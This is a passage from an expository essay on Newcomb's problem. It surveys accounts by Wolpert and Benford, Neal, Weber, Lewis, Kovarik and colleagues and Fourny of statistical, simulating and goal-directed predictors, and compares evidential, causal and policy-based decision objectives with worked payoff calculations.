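Wolpert and Benford also think much of the earlier debate was irrelevant. Their proof works for any predictor better than chance, so they call the stipulation of perfect accuracy a red herring. The proof doesn't use free will, which they consider vague, or causation, which they consider controversial, and it doesn't depend on the payoffs or the order of events. The being could fill the box after the agent has chosen, or even watch it choose, and the mathematics would be the same. In that version, Fearful worries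 that the being will see his choice, and Realist has to believe that he can hide it completely. Realist's assumption looks much less plausible in this form, but Wolpert and Benford decline to say which reading is correct.

Benford and Wolpert published the argument in *Synthese* in 2013. In the abstract of a working-paper version, they refer to two "probabilistic structures" instead of Bayes nets and draw the same conclusions about accuracy and time. In that abstract, the wise being is an antagonist who fills the boxes to reduce the value of the agent's choice. The proof does not depend on this change, and a predictor with its own goals raises separate questions.

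The claim about accuracy needs a qualification, because the proof shows only that the two readings are different. Whether they lead to different choices depends on the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs. If *q* is 0.5003, for example, the readings are still incompatible, but Fearful expects $500,300 from taking one box and $500,700 from taking both, so he agrees with Realist that he should take both.

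### A correlation without a cause

In a footnote to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, says he thinks the argument fails because Realist's reading discards the problem's defining feature, the predictor's having some skill. If the choice and the prediction are statistically independent, the predictor is only guessing. Two-boxers believe that the choice doesn't cause the prediction, but they don't have to believe that the two are independent, since events can be correlated without either causing the other.

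Suppose that half of all choosers have a certain trait, and that the being can detect it and fills the opaque box for exactly those who have it. 90% of people with the trait take one box, and 90% of people without it take both. The being then predicts correctly for 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. All the probabilities are given, and they are consistent.

People still disagree about what to do. Evidential decision theorists expect $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both. Causal decision theorists say that if the chooser doesn't know whether she has the trait, the box has a 1/2 chance of being full whatever she does now, so one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000.

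Wolpert and Benford miss this case because they consider only two variables, the choice and the prediction. An arrow can run between these in either direction, or there can be no arrow. This case has a third variable, the trait, with an arrow to each of the others.

They could correctly reply that if the agent is free to set its own probabilities, 90% accuracy is no longer guaranteed. Someone who would take both boxes with or without the trait has only an even chance of being predicted correctly. Nobody can assume both that the predictor would be 90% accurate about every policy the agent might adopt and that the agent's policy makes no difference to the box. But two-boxers only have to assume that the predictor is 90% accurate about the people who actually face the choice.

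Neal's objection therefore refutes the claim that the paradox disappears once the probabilities are specified, but it doesn't show that the usual description is complete. A record of correct predictions doesn't determine what the being would have predicted if the agent had been disposed to choose differently. With the trait detector, an agent that changes its mind still has the trait, so the box's contents stay the same. If the being had run an exact copy of the agent, the copy would have changed its mind too. Both predictors might have the same record, and only a description of how they work would distinguish them.

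### Saying how the prediction is made

Several philosophers have tried to complete the problem by asking how the predictor could know what the agent will do. In 1977 J. L. Mackie considered the possibilities and concluded that no conceivable kind of situation satisfies everything the problem seems to intend. According to Neal, Mackie thought that if the agent's existing character fixes her choice, it is pointless to ask what she should do. He was less dismissive of the case where her character doesn't rigidly determine her choice, so the predictor isn't perfect. He also considered letting the game repeat, but thought this was against the spirit of the problem.

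José Luis Bermúdez wasn't sure that Mackie had covered every possibility, but he shared the suspicion. In 2018 he challenged anyone who thinks the problem matters to describe a case fully, including how a rational person could come to hold the probabilities it requires.

Some proposed mechanisms work only because they leave the chooser hardly any time to think. Peter Slezak suggested using brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls this ridiculous, with good reason, because the two decision theories conflict only if the chooser can think after the being has filled the box. Any earlier thinking could influence the prediction.

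Simon Burgess's 2004 article *The Newcomb problem: An unqualified resolution* divides the problem into two stages. In the first, the being hasn't yet gathered its information, and the agent can still affect the prediction by becoming someone who will take one box. In the second, the being has gathered its information, and the agent can affect only whether it gets the extra $1,000. Burgess recommends committing to one-boxing in the first stage and choosing both boxes in the second.

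It is hard to follow the first piece of advice and then the second. As in the Up/Down game, the commitment has to be binding, since a good predictor will foresee a later switch. Someone who first hears of the problem in the second stage never had the chance to commit. The dispute over whether to score policies or single actions is partly about whether an agent should follow a policy that it would have been wise to adopt earlier.

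Others deny that the stages are clearly separate. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, hold that the standard argument for two boxes is mistaken, and Neal reports their view that the final choice results from a process that began before the prediction. Wolfgang Spohn similarly holds that thinking about the question only reveals a view the chooser already had. Neal answers that people sometimes reconsider a view and end up with quite a different one. This is true of people, but a predictor able to foresee the reconsideration would still predict the choice correctly.

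### A predictor that works from statistics

Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor that could be built with today's technology. It sorts people into groups by ordinary facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then predicts each person's choice from how often people in their group take one box. Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if one-boxing were equally common in every group, since almost nothing else about people is.

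Neal's worked example divides the population into two groups. In the larger group, which makes up 80% of the population, only 5% of people take one box. In the smaller group, 55% do. If the being predicts that each person will choose as most of their group does, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Neal wants these two figures to be equal, so he has the being randomise. It always predicts one box for the smaller group, and it predicts one box for the larger group with probability 0.139. Its accuracy is then 77.0% for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

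This is nowhere near the almost infallible being of the original story, and Nozick presumed that with a 60% predictor everybody would take both boxes. Neal doubts that, and notes that philosophers who need a number often pick 90% or 95%. In any case 77% is well above the threshold of 0.5005. A chooser who doesn't know her group should expect $770,000 from one box and $231,000 from both if she reasons evidentially. Neal's figures also show what each option is worth within the groups:

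| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 80% | 20% |
| Share who take one box | 5% | 55% |
| Chance that the opaque box is full | 13.9% | 100% |
| Expected payoff of one box | $139,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected payoff of both boxes | $140,000 | $1,001,000 |

In each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because about 73% of them, compared with about 11% of two-boxers, belong to the smaller group, where the box is always full. Taking one box doesn't change which group a person belongs to.

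Neal requires that in a real Newcomb problem, nothing the chooser knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her choice. He criticises a story by Viger and his co-authors for failing this condition. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant takes both boxes, to her classmates' approval, but wins only $1,000 because one box is empty. Neal points out that she could have worked this out beforehand, because she knew what philosophy students generally do. Almost everybody would advise her to take both boxes if she expected that one to be empty.

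The being can avoid this by using groups that people know little about, such as those with a particular gene variant. The chooser can even know her own group, as long as she doesn't know whether its members tend to take one box or two. Neal considers such a chooser facing a predictor that is 70% accurate overall, and assumes she starts out thinking every rate of one-boxing equally likely. Neal calculates that she should still be 70% confident in the prediction if there are two groups of equal size, but only about 63% confident if her group is a fifth of the population. The biggest threat is her private knowledge, because someone who has just thought of an unusual argument for two boxes may doubt that her group's statistics apply to her.

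The being would also have to collect its data dishonestly. People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money, so the being must first convince a large sample of people that it is already an accurate predictor. If the resulting data don't support the accuracy it claimed, it has to start again with a new sample and claim a lower accuracy. Neal admits that nobody is likely to do this and that whether it would work is an empirical question, but he needs only a case that people can imagine without magic.

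There is some evidence that such predictions are possible. In a 1992 study that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a series of prisoner's dilemmas followed by a Newcomb problem. They falsely told the participants that a program from MIT had predicted each person's choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of those who took one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from their earlier answers. These figures are probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

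### Should the chooser take both?

Neal thinks she should, and he starts with an easier case. Suppose the being makes a single prediction for everyone in Toronto, based on what most people there do. The participants know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians take one box, but not which. A participant who thinks she is typical should be 80% confident that the majority will choose as she does. The evidential calculation therefore gives an expected payoff of $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both.

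But in this case either every participant finds the million or nobody does, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers therefore can't defend their choice by arguing that two-boxers end up poorer. Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election are more like this case than the usual Newcomb problem.

Neal then returns to individual predictions. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, favourite books, food and much else. The being predicts correctly 80% of the time, perhaps using church rolls, library records or bowling scores. The chooser doesn't know which of these facts link her choice to the prediction. Neal argues that if she knew, she would take both boxes whatever the links were, so she should take both without knowing.

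The best reply comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who was answering a similar argument by John Pollock. Ahmed says that a chooser faces a different problem once she gets the information, because her choice is then no longer a symptom of what is in the box. It can therefore be rational to take one box while she is ignorant and both once she knows. Anyone who insists that the change doesn't matter, because her choice has no causal effect either way, is assuming that evidential decision theory is false.

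This shows that one-boxers are consistent, but it commits them to an odd attitude towards information. In Neal's two-group example, the ignorant chooser expects $770,000 from taking one box. If somebody offers to tell her which group she is in, she knows that she will then take both boxes whatever she hears. The chance of a full box across the whole population is about 31%, so she expects only about $312,000 if she accepts, assuming that accepting is not itself a clue to her group. By evidential reasoning she should pay a great deal not to be told, although being told wouldn't take any money out of the box. (Neal thinks an evidential chooser would pay for the information in a comparable medical case. With these payoffs she would pay to avoid it.)

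One-boxers can accept this and point out again that people who stay ignorant and take one box average $770,000. The table shows why they do, and also that leaving the $1,000 behind helped none of them. The case for two boxes seems stronger here than in the original story, where readers have to imagine the mechanism. But it doesn't refute someone who thinks an action should get credit for being good news, and Neal accepts that he is relying on intuitions about causes.

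### A predictor that simulates the chooser

Neal doesn't think a predictor could become almost perfect by sorting people into groups. With enough detail about a person, down to the strengths of the connections between her brain cells, the predictor would have to know how the brain works to use the information, and would in effect be simulating her thoughts. Such a simulation is beyond present technology and may never be possible. If it did happen, Neal argues, causal decision theorists should take one box.

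His argument relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, an accurate simulation of the chooser is conscious and has experiences just like hers. When she stands in front of the boxes, she therefore can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice can still affect the prediction, because the being will base its prediction on that choice.

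The sums are simple. Let *s* be the probability that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the being to put $1,000,000 in the real chooser's box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore favours one box when

1,000,000*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*),

or *s* > 1/1,001. If there is one simulation and she has no way to tell which she is, *s* is 1/2 and one-boxing comes out ahead by $499,500. Evidential decision theory gives the same advice, so the two theories no longer disagree.

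A sceptic could reject functionalism, or say that a chooser who might be a simulation isn't facing Newcomb's problem. Neal anticipates the second objection, but thinks one-boxing is right if the case is allowed. The argument also depends on the simulated chooser caring about the real one's winnings. If she cares only about money she will live to spend, and the being switches her off after her choice, she has no reason to take only one box.

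Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the being runs several of them, the chooser may do best by choosing at random. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the being runs three simulations, which make their random draws independently, and goes with the majority. If all of them are certain to take one box, none can change the majority alone, so each has a causal reason to take both. Now let each of the four choosers, three simulated and one real, take one box with probability *p*. A chooser has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, and in that case her choice decides the prediction if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). One-boxing and two-boxing are equally good when

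3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 = 1/4 × 1,000,

or *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000. This holds if she takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The result is less secure than the one for a single simulation, however. If she expects the other simulations to take both boxes, her own choice can't change the prediction, and causal reasoning tells her to take both as well.

Nobody can yet simulate a human chooser, and Neal leaves AI participants out of the standard problem. But simulating software is routine. Anyone with a copy of a program can run it on the same inputs and record what it does, and the program may be unable to tell the trial from the real run. Someone could also predict the program's choice without running it, using statistics on how other programs by the same developer have behaved. By Neal's reasoning, an agent should take one box if the predictor simulated it and both boxes if the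 predictor relied on such statistics, but an agent that knows only how often its predictor has been right can't tell which case it is in.

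## What follows if the predictor is treated as a player with goals?

An agent that doesn't know how the predictor works might still be able to infer what the predictor will do from its goals. The agent found the other party's response this way in the Up/Down game, and several writers have tried the same approach on Newcomb's problem by treating the predictor as a second player.

The story doesn't describe a complete game, though, and anyone who wants one has to supply three things:

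- The predictor's payoffs. The story gives dollar amounts for the agent only.
- The order of moves. The being fills the box first, but what matters in a game is who can respond to whom. If its forecast is as good as watching the choice, the being is in the position of a player who moves second.
- Who observes what. The agent can't see into the opaque box. The story leaves open whether the being has information about this agent's choice or only knows the agent's payoffs.

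### Four games that fit the agent's payoffs

Suppose the predictor wants only to be right, and gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It knows the agent's payoffs but has no information about the agent's choice when it decides whether to fill the opaque box. Neither side can respond to the other, so the game is equivalent to one in which they move at the same time. Taking both boxes dominates for the agent. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

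If the same predictor sees the choice before it fills the box, it will put in the million for a one-boxer and nothing for a two-boxer. The agent can foresee this, so it takes one box.

Other predictors might not care about being right. A hostile one, which wants the agent to get as little as possible, always leaves the box empty, while a generous one always fills it. In both cases the agent's choice has no effect on the contents, so the agent takes both boxes, and the order of moves makes no difference.

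| What the predictor wants | When it fills the box | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be right | At the same time, unseen | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| To be right | After seeing the choice | One box | $1,000,000 |
| The agent to get little | Either | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| The agent to get much | Either | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

The generous predictor fits Newcomb's story badly because it fills the box for two-boxers and so would have a terrible record. The other three predictors are always right in equilibrium, but each meets only one kind of chooser. A predictor that has often been right about both one-boxers and two-boxers must have met people who didn't all see the game the same way or didn't all choose best responses.

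### Weber's dynamic game

The economist Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, combines the first two games into one, in which the agent is unsure whether the predictor can still respond to its choice. In what follows, *r* stands for the $1,000 in the transparent box and *R* for the million. The game has three times:

- Time 1: The being puts either *R* or nothing in the opaque box. It announces that the box will hold *R* only if the agent is certain to take that box alone.
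- Time 1.5: The agent can't see what the being did. It chooses the probability *a* with which it will take both boxes. It believes that with probability *p*, the being will get a second chance.
- Time 2: If the being gets its second chance, it observes *a* and can change the contents of the box. Otherwise the contents stay as they were.

The being loses 1 if the contents don't match its announcement and gets 0 if they do. Both sides know *p*.

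Weber solves the game by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. At time 2, a being that can still revise the box puts in *R* if *a* = 0 and leaves it empty otherwise. It therefore gives nothing to an agent that randomises, as in Nozick's version.

At time 1.5 the agent knows this. If the being put the amount *x* in the box at time 1, the agent expects

- from one box: (1 − *p*)*x* + *pR*
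- from both boxes: *r* + (1 − *p*)*x*

The term (1 − *p*)*x* appears in both lines, so the agent doesn't need to know *x*. Taking one box is better when *pR* > *r*, or *p* > *r/R*. With the usual sums, *r/R* is 0.001. If *p* is exactly 0.001, the agent is indifferent, and Weber has it take one box. Randomising never helps, because it yields *ar* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which is less than the agent would get by taking both boxes for certain.

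With *p* = 0.01, for example, the agent's expected payoffs are

| | Box empty at time 1 | Box full at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $991,000 |

One-boxing is better by $9,000 in each column.

At time 1, the being does the same calculation. It fills the box if *p* is at least 0.001 and leaves it empty if *p* is lower. (The printed paper swaps the symbols for one box and both boxes in a few places, but this result holds.)

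The being's prediction is therefore always right in equilibrium, whatever *p* is. It needs no brain scan or record of past successes, because it knows *p* and can solve the agent's problem as easily as the agent can. The box already holds the right amount by time 2, so the being has no reason to change it even if it can. Some earlier game-theoretic treatments, such as Bar-Hillel and Margalit's in 1972, took the being's accuracy as given. Weber objects that a fixed accuracy is generally inconsistent with equilibrium, because the being's accuracy depends on what both players do.

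The threshold of 0.001 amounts to the same condition as the expected-value argument's threshold of 0.5005. Suppose the being fills the box at time 1 with probability *m*. It is then right about a one-boxer with probability (1 − *p*)*m* + *p*, and about a two-boxer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*m*. These add up to 1 + *p*. The expected-value argument required the two accuracies to add up to more than 1.001, which here means *p* > 0.001. Causal decision theorists can accept the argument in this form because the agent's choice has a chance of changing what is in the box.

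The agent's equilibrium payoff jumps at the threshold, from $1,000 when *p* = 0.0009 to $1,000,000 when *p* = 0.0011, though the being doesn't have to change the contents in either case.

If the being doesn't know *p*, it will sometimes be wrong. When the agents it meets have beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can fill the box every time and be right about 99.9% of them, which is close to the accuracy in the usual story. It could do better by threatening two-boxers with a loss, and Weber imagines a box that explodes. An agent with *p* = 0.0001 would have to fear a loss of $9 million before it took only one box, and an agent with *p* = 0 would ignore any threat. (In the printed version the threat applies only to two-boxers who admit to a low *p*, and they could escape it by claiming a high one. It has to apply to every two-boxer.)

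### Agents who like or dislike risk

These results assume that the agent values each dollar equally. For other agents, Weber finds two thresholds in place of one. If *u* is the agent's utility for money, scaled so that *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(*R*) = 1, the agent takes one box

- if the box was empty at time 1 and *p* ≥ *u*(*r*)
- if the box was full at time 1 and *p* ≥ [*u*(*R* + *r*) − 1] / [*u*(*R* + *r*) − *u*(*r*)]

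If a risk-seeking agent's utility is proportional to the square of its winnings, the thresholds are about 0.000001 and 0.002. Between them, say at *p* = 0.001, the agent always prefers the gamble. If the box is empty, it takes one box, preferring a small chance at a million to a certain $1,000. If the box is full, it takes both, preferring a very good chance of $1,001,000 to a certain million. The being's choice at time 1 is therefore wrong unless the being gets to revise it, and no pair of definite choices is stable. Weber says the being would want to randomise, in which case it would sometimes predict wrongly.

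The predictor could avoid this by threatening to leave the box empty even if it saw the agent take one box. An agent that believed the threat would take both boxes, and the prediction would be right. But the threat isn't credible, because a predictor that wanted to be right would fill the box once it saw the agent take one box. Weber excludes such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player would want to carry out its plan at every later stage. The second game in the table needs the same requirement, because without it there is also an equilibrium in which the predictor has vowed to leave the box empty and the agent takes both boxes.

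Risk-averse agents raise a different difficulty, which is that they can have more than one equilibrium. If utility is proportional to the square root of the winnings, the thresholds are about 0.032 for an empty box and 0.0005 for a full one. At *p* = 0.01, the agent takes one box if it expects the being to have filled it and both if it expects the being to have left it empty. Each expectation is self-fulfilling, so there are two equilibria, one paying $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. Weber's claim that the equilibrium is unique for such agents is therefore wrong between the two thresholds. The being predicts perfectly in both equilibria, but its goals and the agent's beliefs don't determine which one they will reach.

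### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

A natural objection is that *p* turns Newcomb's problem into a different problem. Weber replies that his game only makes explicit the being's payoffs and the agent's beliefs, which the usual story leaves out. His only assumption about the being is that it prefers to be right, and he calls the agent's beliefs the "secret ingredient" that resolves the paradox.

Two-boxers can answer that the story does settle *p*. The box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so *p* = 0, and two-boxing is then the solution to Weber's game. This result doesn't refute one-boxers who also accept that *p* = 0, such as evidential decision theorists, because the agent in the game compares its options causally, with *x* held fixed, and evidential decision theorists reject that method.

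Weber's game better explains why people who reason causally can still feel drawn to one box. They only need to think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the box isn't closed, despite what the story says. Neal's chooser needed to assign almost the same probability, 1 in 1,001, to being a simulation.

The agent gains here because the being can't commit, whereas in the Up/Down game the agent gained by committing itself. When *p* = 0, the being is bound by what it did at time 1. When *p* = 1, it isn't bound at all, and the agent in effect moves first.

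### Two prisoners who predict each other

The being's goals in Weber's game are still a guess, though a modest one. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis replaced the being with someone whose goals are known. He argued that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem in which the other player is the predictor. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already shown that making a Newcomb problem's payoffs symmetrical produces a prisoner's dilemma.

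In Lewis's version, each of two separated people may take $1,000 or decline it. Each gets $1,000,000 if the other declines. The table gives the first person's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second declines | Second takes $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First declines | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| First takes $1,000 | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

The first person has the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, and nothing she does affects whether she gets the million. The only apparent difference is that her million depends on what the other person does rather than on a prediction.

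Lewis removes this difference in three steps. First, the million only has to depend on some process whose result could support a prediction. Nobody has to make the prediction, and the process can take place before, during or after the choice. Second, the best example of such a process is putting a replica of the chooser in the same situation and seeing what it does. Third, another person in the same situation is a kind of replica, though perhaps a poor one.

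Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree even when the replica is a poor one. Lewis averages the chooser's confidence that the process is right if she takes the $1,000 and her confidence that it is right if she declines. The two theories disagree whenever this average is above 0.5005, which is the familiar condition on the two accuracies.

Lewis would take the $1,000 in both problems, and someone who declines it in both is equally consistent. His argument rules out treating the two problems differently. It also gives a reason to take Newcomb's problem seriously even if it seems fanciful, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

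Bermúdez objected in 2013 that a prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem have conflicting requirements. For a prisoner's dilemma to be a Newcomb problem, he argued, the players must know that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But then they can practically rule out the outcomes in which one takes the $1,000 and the other declines, and a real prisoner's dilemma needs those outcomes. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that Lewis never assumed such high confidence. Suppose each player thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will choose as she does. By evidential reasoning, she expects $600,000 from declining and $401,000 from taking the $1,000, so evidential and causal decision theory disagree, yet there is still a 40% chance that the players will choose differently. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also sides with Lewis.

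However, the similarity has to be of the right kind. Badici discusses an example by Jordan Howard Sobel in which a player is nearly certain that she will take the money and, for unrelated reasons, that the other player will too. So she is nearly certain they will choose alike, but if she declined, she would still expect the other player to take it. Badici accepts the example and answers that a replica in Lewis's sense has to reason as she does, not just reach the same decision.

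If Lewis's version is treated as a game, each person ends up with $1,000. The second person gains nothing from predicting correctly, and he would have to give up $1,000 of his own to "fill" the first person's box, so he won't.

### Playing again, and being simulated

That answer changes if the players expect to meet again. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022), the online edition of a 2004 conference paper, Schmidt-Petri uses Lewis's equivalence to argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions, with two-boxers right about a single game and one-boxers right if the game repeats an indefinite number of times.

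Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Each player declines the $1,000 until the other takes it once, and from then on takes it every time. A player who takes it now gains $1,000 in this round and loses $999,000 in every later one. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so declining is better when

999,000 × δ/(1 − δ) > 1,000,

or δ > 0.001. If the players know which round is the last, the arrangement collapses. They will take the money in that round whatever has happened before, so they have no reason to decline in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

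Schmidt-Petri's reading explains why both answers can seem right, but it doesn't fit the original story, in which only the being plays a long series of games. The agent chooses once, so it has no later rounds at stake.

Simulating a game can take the place of repeating it. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two AI agents that play a game once, after watching a simulation of themselves playing it. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because agents that have seen a simulation know they are real and therefore defect.

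The simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a fixed probability, say 1%, of rejecting each request for a simulation. The agents at the deepest level choose without watching a simulation. The agents one level up see the result and then choose, and so on up to the real agents, whose choices alone determine the payoffs. Agents at every level know how many simulations are below them, but not whether they are being simulated themselves.

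Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, meaning that the same strategies give the same expected payoffs in both. If the device runs each further simulation with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* simulations run is *pᵏ*(1 − *p*). The rounds of a repeated game that continues with probability *p* have the same weights, once the payoffs are scaled to an average. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last.

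Lewis's payoffs show how this affects an agent's choice. Suppose the agents decline the $1,000 as long as everyone in the simulations below them did. An agent deciding whether to take it is real with probability 1 − *p*, in which case taking it gains $1,000. With probability *p* the agent is simulated, and everyone above will see what it did and take the money as well, which costs its real counterpart $999,000. Declining is better when

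999,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*),

which again gives *p* > 0.001.

The agents can cooperate in this way without accepting the one-boxer's reasoning. Each cooperates because the other may observe its choice and respond, so causal decision theory is enough. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, and so are unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect that agents would normally use the device only if all of them gained from it, since each would have to agree to take part.

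The simulations must also be indistinguishable from reality. Kovarik and colleagues are confident this is possible when, for example, two donors each give a trusted third party a short program that decides how much to donate. It would be much harder if the programs had access to the donors' bank accounts, because somebody would then have to simulate the bank. And if the device always runs exactly three simulations, the agents can count them and know when the game is real, which leaves them in the original one-shot game.

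### Players who take perfect prediction for granted

So far, each player has compared its options while holding the other side's strategy fixed, as a Nash equilibrium requires. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) drops this assumption. It studies games in which players move in turn and each assumes that earlier players foresaw its move and responded to it. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy call this a "Stackelberg competition with the past".

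In one example, Peter can trust Mary or not. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can honour his trust, which gives each of them 1, or betray it, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, Mary would betray him, so Peter doesn't trust her. If Mary reasons in the new way, she thinks that if she were going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and would not have trusted her. She therefore honours his trust, and both get 1.

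Mary accepts that her choice has no causal effect on Peter's earlier move, but she holds that his move would have been different if hers had been. Fourny and colleagues compare this to measurements on entangled particles, which depend on each other although neither causes the other. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but disagree about whether the prediction would have been different if they had chosen differently. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, adds that Newcomb's problem is underspecified because it doesn't settle this.

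The 2017 paper extends the idea to games like Up/Down, in which players choose separately. It works by repeated elimination. Find the most that each player can guarantee itself, strike out every outcome that gives some player less, and repeat with the outcomes that remain. In the Up/Down game this takes two rounds:

1. The agent can guarantee itself 2 by playing Down, which eliminates Up and Left, where it would get 1.
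2. Up can now lead only to Right, so it guarantees the agent 3 and eliminates Down and Left. Left could lead only to Down, where the other party gets 1, and this eliminates Down and Right, where the other party gets 0.

Only Up and Right is left. The agent gets 3, as much as from a visible commitment to Up, without having to show the other party anything. (Fourny excludes games with ties, and the other party's payoffs include two zeros. Changing either slightly doesn't affect the result.)

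When such an equilibrium exists, it is unique and Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. But it doesn't always exist. In the first game in the table of predictors, the outcome where the agent takes one box and that box is full survives the elimination if the predictor slightly prefers being right about one-boxers. If the predictor slightly prefers being right about two-boxers, no outcome survives.

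The payoffs, the order of moves and what each player knows are therefore still not enough to settle the agent's choice. In that first game, the agent gets $1,000 if both players are ordinary, and can get $1,000,000 if both take perfect prediction for granted. Fourny points out that the players don't have to predict each other perfectly as long as they believe they do. Both have to believe it, though, because an agent that takes one box gets nothing if the predictor is an ordinary player that expected it to take both.

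### Is the predictor a player at all?

All the games that include the predictor as a player give it preferences, but it may have none. A process without preferences counts as part of nature, like the weather, under the textbook distinction between players and nature. Lewis remarks that Newcomb's problem could be fully automated, with a computer that sends a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box. Such a computer doesn't choose a best response, because no outcome is better or worse for it.

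Bermúdez makes a similar point against Lewis. He says that a prisoner's dilemma requires strategic choice, in which each side must consider what the other wants and expects, while Newcomb's problem requires only parametric choice, in which the agent takes the rest of the world as given. Badici replies that Newcomb's problem has enough elements of a game that two such problems together count as a strategic game. This defends Lewis well, because his two predictors are also choosers with money at stake. It gives less support for treating the predictor in the original story as a player, because that predictor has nothing at stake unless someone adds a stake to the story.

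Weber covers that case by noting that a device could replace the being's last move in his game. With probability *p*, the device would make sure the box was full for a one-boxer and empty for anyone else, and otherwise it would do nothing. The agent's choice would be the same. Weber prefers a being with goals because the goals explain why it would behave this way.

The predictor's goals matter to the agent only for working out the predictor's response rule. An agent that already knows the rule doesn't need them. If nobody knows the rule, a designer can still assign the predictor imaginary payoffs and get a definite answer, but that answer could be any of the four in the table, depending on which payoffs and timing the designer picks.

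## Should the objective score single actions or whole policies?

Even an agent that knows how others respond has to decide whether its objective should score single actions or whole policies. It can compare actions one at a time if the others react only to what it does. But if they react to its policy, perhaps because they have read its code or watched it for years, the policy has effects that the action itself doesn't have. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should still count those effects once the others have responded.

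### Three formulas

Let *o* be what the agent has observed by the time it acts. Let π be a policy, so that π(*o*) is the action the policy prescribes after *o*. The three objectives are

- evidential expected utility: *V(a)* = Σ *P(r | a, o)* · *u(a, r)*
- causal expected utility: *U(a)* = Σ *P(r |* do(*a*)*, o)* · *u(a, r)*
- policy expected utility: *W(π)* = Σ *P(r, o |* do(π)*)* · *u(π(o), r)*

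The first two sums run over the possible responses, and the third runs over responses and observations together. The do-notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that an outside intervention sets the action to *a* without changing anything earlier. If the action can't influence the response, *P(r |* do(*a*)*, o)* equals *P(r | o)*, as in the simpler causal formula for Newcomb's problem.

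An agent that maximises *V* or *U* picks an action based on what it has seen. An agent that maximises *W* picks the policy that does best on average over everything it might have seen, including things it now knows didn't happen. It then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it actually saw.

Scoring single actions and scoring whole policies often lead to the same choices. If the policy affects the others only through the action the agent takes, the best policy is to take the best action after each observation. The two objectives can lead to different choices when the policy also affects the outcome in another way, such as through a prediction of what the agent will do.

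### When both boxes are transparent

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent sees nothing that tells it what the predictor did, and maximising either *V* or *W* leads it to take one box. The two objectives lead to different choices in a variant that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli use as a test case in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). In this variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

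Suppose the agent sees the million. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Evidential decision theorists do too. They took one box in the original problem because that choice was evidence that the million was there, but an agent that can already see the contents learns nothing about them from its choice.

A policy has to say what the agent would do in either case, so there are four to compare:

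| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 1% | $10,010 |

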